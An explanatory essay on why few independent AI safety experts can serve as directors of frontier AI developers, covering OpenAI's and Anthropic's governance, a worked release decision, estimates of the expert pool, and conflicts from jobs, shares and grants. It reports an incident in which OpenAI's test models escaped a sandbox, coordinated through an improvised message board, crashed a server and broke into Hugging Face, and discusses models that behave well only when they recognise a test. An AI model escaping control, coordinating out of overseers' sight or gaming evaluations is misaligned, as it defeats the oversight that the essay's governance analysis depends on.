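# The scarcity of independent AI safety experts who can serve as directors of frontier AI developers

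## What directors of an AI developer do and why some need technical knowledge

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board of directors, as at any corporation, is a small group that meets periodically and has authority over the managers. Unlike most boards, it may have to decide whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could escape its developer's control. Few people can judge the evidence on these questions, and most of them work for a developer, hold shares in one, or depend on money from someone with an interest in one.

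For a board seat, a safety expert is someone whose own technical work equips them to judge evidence about whether an advanced AI model is dangerous or under control. An independent director is a board member with no job, payment or relationship that would bias their judgement about the company, although legal definitions are narrower. Finding people who are both is hard, partly because of the work a board does.

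### The work of a board

A board appoints the chief executive and can remove them. It also oversees the company's risks and approves decisions too large for managers to make alone, such as the annual budget or a sale of the business. Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) that investors in venture-backed start-ups usually insist on board seats to protect their money, which gives them influence over all of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from that pattern, citing safety as a reason.

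A board's strongest power is dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used it on 17 November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within a week, and only one member of the old board kept a seat on the new one. The directors said that they could not do their job because they could not rely on what Altman told them. That complaint deserves as much attention as the lesson usually drawn from the episode, which is that a board's formal power can achieve little against a united workforce.

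All boards share that dependence to some degree. Most directors serve part time, alongside another career, and they learn about the company mainly from papers that its managers write. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how much can happen below their line of sight. On 21 July the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests, and had gone on to break into another company's systems. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring, pieced together the earlier warnings:

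- In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not grasp what this meant.
- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

The coalition could not find out whether anyone had told the directors responsible for safety about any of this. Directors who did not know about the message board could hardly have asked about it.

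Boards do their detailed work through committees, small groups of directors that study one area and either decide on the board's behalf or report back to it. Committees for audit, executive pay and nominating new directors are standard. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee as well. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees. OpenAI's had four members in late 2025, and Anthropic's had two in October 2026. On committees this small, a single appointment can determine whether any member can understand the technical evidence.

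### How authority runs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 it has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time of the change and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation controls the Group despite its minority stake because it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

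The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. When it was formed in May 2024, its members included Altman and several of the company's technical staff, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left it later that year. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state dropped any objection to the restructuring, sets out the committee's present powers. The SSC may require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

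The memorandum also keeps the SSC's chair off the Group's board, though the chair sees the board's papers and attends its meetings as a non-voting observer. Almost all the other directors sit on both the Foundation's and the Group's boards. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to move a second director to a Foundation-only seat, but the coalition Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that it had not yet named one. The coalition also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC with its oversight.

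There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to discuss this when O'Brien interviewed him for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. Neither he nor OpenAI has disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it caught something that the managers had missed.

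Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no foundation above it, and its distinctive safeguard is the way its directors are chosen. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its board. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which pays them nothing. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they could at first elect one of five directors, and would later elect two and then three. The trustees select new trustees in consultation with Anthropic, and advise its board and leadership on the risks of advanced AI.

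When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the trust's holding gave it the right to elect four of seven directors, while the seven co-founders held 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A news summary, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, reports that the trustees fill three seats freely but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill the seventh, which is potentially the tie-breaking one. Anthropic has put its president, a co-founder, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the summary is right, the founders would have at least a voice in filling the seventh seat.

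The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can elect and remove directors, but only the directors could dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's prospectus. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing closely and judged the trust to be "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). His remark points to a difference in where the two companies need technical knowledge. OpenAI needs it on one committee with the power to stop releases, while Anthropic needs it among its directors and also needs trustees who can recognise it in a candidate.

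### One release decision

An invented, simplified case with realistic evidence shows where directors need technical knowledge. A developer has finished a new model and hopes to launch it in two weeks. Managers give the board's safety committee a paper with two main results. The model succeeded in 5% of attempts at tasks that stand in for the hard steps of a cyberattack, well under the 20% at which company policy requires stricter protection. A hired team tried 300 times to get past the safeguards, which are filters that block harmful requests, and failed every time. The managers conclude that the safeguards suffice and ask for approval.

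A careful director with no technical training can do a lot with this paper. She can ask who ran the tests, whether their pay depends on the launch date, and whether anyone on the staff disagreed, and she can offer to hear that person without a manager present. She can check that the tests covered the version going on sale and ask what the company would do if the conclusion turned out wrong a month later. She can also compare the paper with the company's written policy, which can reveal serious gaps. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noticed from public documents that OpenAI had classed its model Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities, while its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, still specified no safeguards for models at that level.

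A safety expert who saw the 5% would ask how hard the testers had tried to raise it. A model's score depends on the tools, time, instructions and extra training on similar tasks that testers give it, and above all on how many tries it gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who can make 50 attempts and tell when one has worked is then much more likely to succeed than the paper's 5% suggests. Specialists call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and a low score without it may show only that the testers stopped early.

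She would also want to know whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and an artificial scenario can resemble those tests. If a model behaved well only in such scenarios, its results would be reassuring but poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The expert would ask whether staff had searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looked like a test, and whether its behaviour changed when they replaced contrived tasks with ones copied from real work.

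A director can also ask what evidence would change the managers' minds. Three hundred failed attacks still leave room for a failure rate not far below 1%, because if one attack in a hundred could get through, a team would see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. An actuary could do that calculation, but it takes someone who has attacked such filters to ask whether the hired team used the methods a capable adversary would use, and which new method would make the 300 results irrelevant if it appeared next week. If the managers cannot name any finding that would have led them to delay, the tests had little bearing on their decision.

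A lay director could bring a written list of these questions to the meeting, and it would help, but she would still have to judge the replies. If a manager says that the team "used standard elicitation methods and saw no sign of test recognition", she has to know whether that answers her question or evades it. She also has to notice gaps that the list doesn't cover. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on the tests in question. Someone who had run such tests might have thought to ask whether the monitoring covered tests as well as the products on sale.

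One expert will not cover every risk. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's concerns included agents that leak data after reading malicious text, theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), models that help people make biological weapons, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Someone who knows how to test a model for cyberattack skills may have no special insight into mental health.

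### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they must exercise judgement on behalf of one party but have another interest or duty that could bias it. The conflict comes from the person's position, so an honest director can have one even if it has never led to a bad decision.

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. A director with a large holding in a developer loses money if a delayed release lowers the share price. Anthropic addresses this directly by barring its trustees from having any financial stake in the company.

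Loyalty to an employer or funder can bias a director's judgement even if they own no shares. Two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain raised this as a possible conflict, since those companies have a stake in what OpenAI sells. A researcher whose laboratory depends on grants from a developer's investor could have a similar conflict. Most OpenAI directors also have divided loyalties because they owe duties to both the Foundation and the Group. The memorandum with California addresses this through annual training.

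A shared outlook is harder to identify. A candidate who trained alongside a developer's researchers and believes, as they do, that careful companies ought to stay at the front of the race might approve a release that an outsider would question. She would have neither money nor a job at stake, so selling shares would not help. A person convinced that nobody should build such models would also arrive with a conclusion already formed. Some would deny that this counts as a conflict, since every director has opinions. The memorandum's standard for independent directors refers to a "relationship or interest" that could compromise judgement, and leaves the Group's board to apply it. A director who only shared the developer's beliefs would probably meet that standard.

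These ties are so common among safety experts because people learn to answer the harder questions in a release decision by building advanced models, testing them or trying to break them. Before release, developers hold the newest models, along with the training records and the results of failed tests. An outside researcher who wants to study them needs the developer's permission and sometimes its money. The experience needed to judge a developer therefore usually comes from working in or around one. A board that refuses everyone with such a history may end up with directors who cannot interpret the evidence, but if it accepts them freely, it may get directors who have reasons to interpret the evidence in the developer's favor.

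Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. His technical standing is a strong reason to want him there, though an outsider might hesitate because of his history with the company. Yet in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. For now, outsiders can apply that standard to the SSC only in part, because most of its work is confidential.

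## How many people could fill the seats

By a middle estimate, perhaps three people in the world have the technical standing to judge a frontier model's safety, no tie to any developer, and the time and desire to sit on a board. The estimates range from nobody under stricter assumptions to about forty under generous ones. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and if each wanted two such directors, they would need twelve. The estimates start from a count of people working in the field, but most of the later steps are guesses, so the estimates are more useful for showing what causes the shortage than for predicting its exact size.

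### The size of the field

In 2022 an analyst estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on other work such as policy. In September 2025 the same analyst estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 outside it. Both estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

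The analyst searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He or she used judgement to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list included 70 organisations, a few of which had closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute had the largest team, with 50 people. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had 31. More than three-quarters of the organisations had ten people or fewer.

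The analyst counted only 90 technical safety staff at frontier developers, about 15% of the 620 people at organisations still active. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Several readers doubted these figures, and one thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. The analyst replied that the count covered only full-time safety teams identifiable from their published research, and conceded that it might be too low. Developers may also employ many engineers who spend some of their time on safety.

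The count leaves out other people too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also omitted academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the word. Other errors inflate the count, such as one organisation appearing twice on the technical list. The list credited a Cambridge centre with 25 non-technical staff, but one of its members guessed that only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. A reader had made a similar complaint about the 2022 figure of 100 for non-technical work, saying 55 was closer, so part of the apparent fivefold growth in that work may come from loose definitions.

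Corrections to the technical estimates have mostly been upward. One reader noticed that the analyst's new estimates for past years were well above the old ones and inferred that the current figure was probably too low by 50 to 100%, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200.

The analyst fitted a curve to the data and found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010. The curve assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it opened, which inflates the early years and makes growth look slower. The estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 26% a year. At 21%, the field would have reached roughly 730 people by late 2026. Developers have grown faster than the safety field. OpenAI, for example, went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

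A newer count measures papers instead of staff. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. There were 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come.

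The compilers also searched the full text of 954 of the 2026 papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in only 150. The other 804 came largely from people a list of safety organisations would miss. This is the best evidence that the count of 600 is too low.

Publishing a paper does not make someone a candidate for a board. Many authors are students, and most of the papers cover subjects that are not closely related to release decisions. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 papers. Tests for dangerous capabilities account for 55, and AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, accounts for nine. The true imbalance is smaller, because much of the work on those last two subjects appears in company reports and blog posts, which the compilers did not count. Even so, a board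 that wants someone to question a 5% score on a cyberattack test would find that most published safety researchers have specialised in other subjects.

### From 600 people to a handful

The candidate pool consists of safety experts who are senior enough, free enough and willing to serve. The table starts with the technical staff and applies five conditions in turn. It leaves out people in non-technical work because few of them could judge the evidence for themselves. The 85% of staff who work outside developers comes from the 2025 count, and all the other percentages are illustrative.

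| Condition | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Senior enough for a board | 10%: 60 | 15%: 90 | 20%: 240 |
| Not employed by a developer | 50%: 30 | 85%: 77 | 85%: 204 |
| No shares in a developer | 50%: 15 | 60%: 46 | 80%: 163 |
| No funding from an interested party | 20%: 3 | 30%: 14 | 60%: 98 |
| Willing and free to serve | 15%: under 1 | 25%: 3 | 40%: 39 |

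Each percentage has to describe the people who passed the conditions above it, because the ties overlap. Suppose that 50 of 100 senior experts work for developers and that 40 of the 100 own shares in one, including 35 of the employees. Removing the employees leaves 50 people, of whom five own shares, so 45 pass. Applying the overall figure of 60% without shares to those 50 would give 30, which is too low because that figure still reflects the 35 shareholders already removed as employees.

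The overlap can also make the pool smaller than it looks. Among experts outside the developers, the most senior may be the most likely to have worked at one earlier and kept their stock. If so, a smaller percentage of senior experts than of junior staff would hold no stock.

Two rough checks are consistent with the figure of 90 senior people. The 2025 list had 68 active organisations, and if each had one or two people able to lead technical work, the total would be between 68 and 136. Also, anyone with more than about four years in the field by late 2026 must have been among the 300 or so technical staff of 2022, and 90 is a little under a third of those. A board that insisted on ten years' experience would have very few candidates to choose from. One person who was active in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic risks from AI then. But candidates can have seniority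 from a neighbouring field such as computer security, and a sensible board would count it.

The 85% is the only percentage based on a count, but it describes the whole field, and developers may well employ a larger share of the senior people. If they employ half of those people, the middle estimate falls from three to two.

The funding condition could move the answer further. Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, is by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder in the conference papers, but only 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers acknowledge it. The share of university researchers without funding from interested parties may therefore be higher than the share used in the table. Acknowledgements are weak evidence, because they can omit a grant that pays for a whole laboratory, and they provide little evidence about nonprofits that publish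 elsewhere. But if 70% of the remaining candidates had no such funding, instead of the 30% in the middle column, the final number would be eight.

Each estimate is a product of several assumptions, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a much larger disagreement about the result. The generous estimate is almost ninety times the strict one, although no single assumption differs between them by more than a factor of three. The estimate of three people therefore deserves little weight.

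The table is more informative about the steps at which candidates drop out. If a board ignored shares and funding and excluded only developers' current employees, the middle column would end with 19 people. If it accepted those employees too, the column would end with 22. So on these assumptions there are enough willing experts for a dozen seats, and financial ties account for most of the shortage. Consistent with this, OpenAI has found two experts for its Safety and Security Committee, Kolter and Christiano, but a board that excluded former employees could not have appointed Christiano.

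### How many seats there are

The figure of twelve is for how many expert directors developers ought to have, not how many vacancies they have advertised. It assumes two experts on each board, because a lone expert could not cover every risk and would have no colleague able to check her judgement.

The six developers in this calculation are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nvidia is better known for its chips than its models, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, so another list of developers could easily be longer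 or shorter.

The accord asks each company for four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor

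According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems found. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so committee members would have to decide for themselves whether an auditor's method was good enough. The published summaries call for an independent committee but mention no technical qualification, so a company could comply with a committee of retired executives.

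The accord also increases demand for the same few experts elsewhere, because internal teams and outside evaluators both need people who know how to test models. Anyone who takes one of these jobs acquires a tie to the developer. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, had about 50 technical staff between them in the 2025 count. If they became the signatories' auditors, their senior staff would be poor candidates for the boards that receive the audits.

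The companies have little time to recruit expert directors. On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company could in theory recruit an expert director in eight weeks, but a search that properly checked the candidate's shares, grants and past employers would probably take longer, and a company in a hurry is likely to use directors it already has.

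Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had suitable committees before those dates were set. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research. If Anthropic uses this committee to meet its commitment, it could satisfy the accord without appointing a safety expert.

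Three weeks after the accord, Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) connects the appointment with the pressure that a stock-market listing would put on the company's unusual structure. Stubbs will help choose directors but will not fill one of the twelve seats himself. He may be better placed than a banker or a diplomat to recognise a strong technical candidate, but his field is cosmology, and his appointment does not add to the pool of AI safety experts who could serve as directors.

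A law could raise demand far more than a voluntary accord. Fan and Nguyen's requirement for a safety committee would cover start-ups far from the frontier. If even fifty start-ups had to seat one expert each, they would need more people than the generous estimate in the table. A start-up that sells software built on another company's model hardly needs a director who can judge tests for dangerous capabilities. A legislature would do better to limit the requirement to developers of the most capable models, because otherwise those developers would have to compete for experts with start-ups that have little need for them.

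Each expert can usually fill only one seat, because frontier AI developers mostly can't share directors the way ordinary companies do when specialists are scarce. An interlock, in which the same person serves as a director of two competitors, can break US antitrust law, and it would give her access to both companies' secrets.

Growth in the field will help, but slowly. If the middle percentages stayed the same and technical staff kept growing at 21% a year, the pool would take between six and seven years to rise from three to twelve. This is probably optimistic, because most new entrants are junior and developers are hiring many of them. If directors served for six years on average, two of the twelve seats would also need refilling every year.

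### AI expertise on ordinary boards

Large companies in general have few directors who know much about AI. MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024) estimated that 2.4% of directors, about 580 of 24,035, had direct expertise in it. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indices and rates companies, used the language model GPT-4 to classify the directors from their biographies. One company in five had at least one direct expert in AI, whereas 97% of boards had someone with financial expertise.

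The figure dates from March 2024, and the boards have presumably recruited since then. It was uncertain even at the time. MSCI checked 254 profiles and found that GPT-4 had classified direct expertise correctly in 93% of them. At that error rate, the model would have misclassified almost 1,700 directors overall, about three times as many as it identified as experts. The checked profiles may have been unusually hard cases, and the errors may have fallen in both directions. But when experts are this rare, even a low false positive rate can account for much of the total.

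MSCI also set a low bar for expertise, which was reasonable for its purpose. A director counted as a direct expert if she had worked in machine learning or held an advanced degree in computational linguistics. Such a director can tell a retailer whether a forecasting system is worth buying, or ask what happens to the customer data it uses. More and more boards need this kind of AI literacy. But someone who spent ten years building systems that recommend films may never have tried to draw a hidden ability out of a model or considered whether it had detected that it was being tested. A developer's board could therefore have several experts by MSCI's definition and still have nobody able to challenge the managers' safety evidence.

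MSCI also found that AI experts were less overcommitted than any other group of directors, including those with no AI expertise. Investors worry about directors who sit on too many boards to do any of the work well, and MSCI had expected AI experts to be at risk of this because there were so few of them. In early 2024, at least, companies were not competing for the AI experts already on boards. Either the companies did not yet see a need for them, or the experts were turning down offers.

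### Why candidates might refuse

The last condition in the table, that a candidate be willing and available, has the least evidence behind it. Pay, legal liability and lost research time could each deter candidates, and lost research time is probably the most serious of the three.

Low pay is unlikely to deter academics, because director's fees would add to their university salaries. The form of payment matters more. Listed American companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, which would give a safety expert the financial interest that the board was trying to avoid. A developer could prevent this by paying its expert directors entirely in cash. No ordinary fee would make up the difference for people who could earn far more as a developer's employee, but those who have already turned such jobs down presumably care about something other than money.

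Legal liability is usually less of a risk for directors than it sounds. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law allows a company to shield its directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Companies also commonly buy insurance for their directors. An expert might still reasonably fear that people would expect more of her than of her colleagues, since she was the one who could have understood the warning signs. After a disaster, the damage to her reputation could be worse than anything a court imposed.

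The harm to her research is harder to insure against. If the work took one day a week, she would lose a fifth of her research time, and in an organisation of five people, a common size in this field, everyone would feel the loss of its leader for that day. She would also have to keep the developer's secrets, so she might see the most important evidence of her career and be unable to publish it. Readers would have reason to discount whatever she did publish about that developer or its rivals. If her influence comes from being an independent critic, she would give up part of that role by joining the board. A candidate who thinks the board has little real power will probably decide that her research is worth more.

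Developers could reduce some of these drawbacks by paying for a deputy at the expert's organisation or agreeing in advance on what she may publish. But paying for a deputy means paying her employer, so a board trying to make the seat more attractive would have to be careful not to create a new tie between her and the developer.

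## Jobs, shares and grants that tie safety experts to the developers

A safety expert can have five main ties to a developer: a job, shares, a grant, a contract, and an outlook shared with the people who run it. One tie often brings others. A researcher who takes a job usually gets shares and makes friends there, and she may later run a nonprofit on money from former colleagues. But the ties differ in how they might sway a director and how easily a board could find them, so a board that asks only about past employers will miss many of them.

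### Jobs

Safety researchers join developers partly for access to models that outsiders see late and incompletely, and partly for computing power. Testing whether a change in training makes a model more honest may require training the model several times, and few universities could pay for that with a model near the frontier. Developers also pay better, largely because part of the pay is in shares. Even governments find it hard to compete. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, says that government safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have struggled to keep their staff.

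About 15% of the technical safety staff in the 2025 count worked for a developer. Nobody seems to have counted how many used to work for one, but the share could be much higher among senior people because they move between employers. Christopher Olah, who helped establish interpretability research, has worked for three of the six companies that signed the White House accord. He spent three years at Google Brain, joined OpenAI in 2018 and then co-founded Anthropic, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*.

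A current employee has a reason to go easy on her employer, who can promote or dismiss her. The effect of a past job is harder to predict. Someone who left on good terms may give old colleagues the benefit of the doubt when their evidence is thin, while someone who left in protest may read the same evidence as proof that she was right to go. An outside researcher who plans to apply to a developer next year also has a reason not to offend it. A board can learn about past jobs from a CV, but it has to ask about planned applications or a spouse who works at a developer.

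Contracts and trade-secret law also commonly forbid former staff to reveal their old employer's unpublished methods and results, often with no end date. This does little harm if a researcher joins the board of the company she left, where she can see the same kind of papers again, but it matters more if she joins a rival's board. Suppose she knows that her old employer tried a certain safeguard and found a way around it, and managers at the rival now propose to rely on the same one. She isn't allowed to tell them. She could press them to test it harder, but if her suggestions were too specific, they would reveal the secret.

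Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and in its exit papers it threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. When journalists reported this in May 2024, the company said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Others did sign, and for a time outsiders could not tell whether they were silent about OpenAI because they had no complaints or because they had promised not to criticise it.

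### Shares

An employee who owns shares still has a financial interest in the company after she leaves. Start-ups typically promise a new employee a fixed number of shares or options, which she earns, or "vests", over about four years. If she leaves after two years, she keeps half, which the company cannot normally take back. Private companies often add the condition that vested stock becomes fully hers only when the company is sold or lists on a stock exchange.

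Suppose a researcher owns 0.01% of a developer valued at $850 billion. Her stake is worth $85 million before dilution and tax. Dilution is the fall in her percentage when the company issues new shares. If investors pay full price for those shares, her stake keeps its value, because she owns a smaller part of a more valuable company. Shares issued to staff as pay do reduce its value. If those made up 10% of the enlarged total, her stake would be worth $76.5 million, and tax at 35% would leave about $50 million. If she received the same percentage when the company was worth $8.5 billion, it was worth $850,000 at the time. She need not have been very senior to receive it, or have done any work for the company since.

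If she sat on the board's safety committee, a delay that took 1% off the share price would cost her $850,000 on paper, more than large companies usually pay a director in a year. Her shares would also make her careful up to a point, as people sometimes argue, because she would lose money in a disaster. But if a disaster would halve the share price, the delay would benefit her financially only if it made disaster less likely by more than two percentage points, since 2% of 50% is 1%. The public might want the delay for a tenth of that reduction, because strangers would suffer most of the harm and their losses wouldn't affect her finances.

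These sums can also change quickly. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the second day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 0.01% stake was worth roughly $150 million at the offer price, $201 million at the opening and $160 million at the end of the second day. A director with such a stake could gain or lose more in a week than she would earn in a career at a university.

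Selling shares in a private company is slow, because these companies usually restrict sales and let staff sell only in occasional organised rounds. Some staff also don't want to sell. Before the listing, would-be buyers of Anthropic shares were struggling to find employees willing to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. If that is right, some of the people with the largest stakes are keeping them because they expect the company to do even better, which is a second reason to question their judgement of it.

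A listing helps only gradually, because existing holders are bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out a schedule with many stages, some of which come after the company's results for the second quarter of its 2027 financial year. The earliest stages cover former employees and consultants as well as current staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Someone who recently left Anthropic and wanted to join one of the accord's board committees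 probably couldn't dispose of most of her stock before January, the target for the committees' first meetings.

Nobody knows how many safety experts own shares in a developer. The middle estimate of the candidate pool uses a guess that 40% of senior people outside the developers do. Two of the better-known safety researchers, Olah and Jared Kaplan, are among Anthropic's largest individual shareholders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' shares from the prospectus. Olah's 242.9 million were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and Kaplan, who helped develop Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, has almost as many.

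Smaller holdings are much harder to discover. In the US, anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose the holding. Five percent of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion, so a former researcher with an $85 million stake is far below the threshold. If she became a director of a listed company, she would have to report her shares in it, but that rule would not cover her shares in its rivals, so the board would have to ask her about them.

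A board should probably ask candidates about indirect holdings too. Fan and Nguyen describe AI start-ups as an insulated world in which the same venture capital firms and big technology companies have repeatedly invested in the same circle of companies. Someone who owns shares in Google indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic, because Google is one of its investors. Almost anyone with a pension has a trivial interest of this kind, and a board that excluded them all would have almost no candidates left. It makes more sense to ask how much of a candidate's wealth depends on the developer.

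Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect most of its directors as "financially disinterested". It is unclear whether that description would rule out a professor whose laboratory depended on grants from a large shareholder, and many candidates are in that position.

### Philanthropists who own part of a developer

Most safety researchers work outside the developers, and many depend on grants. In the 2025 count, about 130 people were in university groups, and about 350 more were mostly at nonprofits and small companies, which have no tax or tuition revenue. Some of the biggest donors made money from AI. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names two who fund research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of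 Skype.

Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

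The couple have had links to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, which brought them no shares, and that Moskovitz joined the $124 million investment round that got Anthropic started in 2021. He was also an observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Tuna said this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

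It hasn't quite done that, partly because outsiders can't see where the stake went. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Moskovitz wrote that the shares were "entirely in our foundation", but Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic by name. That doesn't show where the shares are, because the filing groups private investments under general headings and the couple may have more than one foundation. Berger said the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

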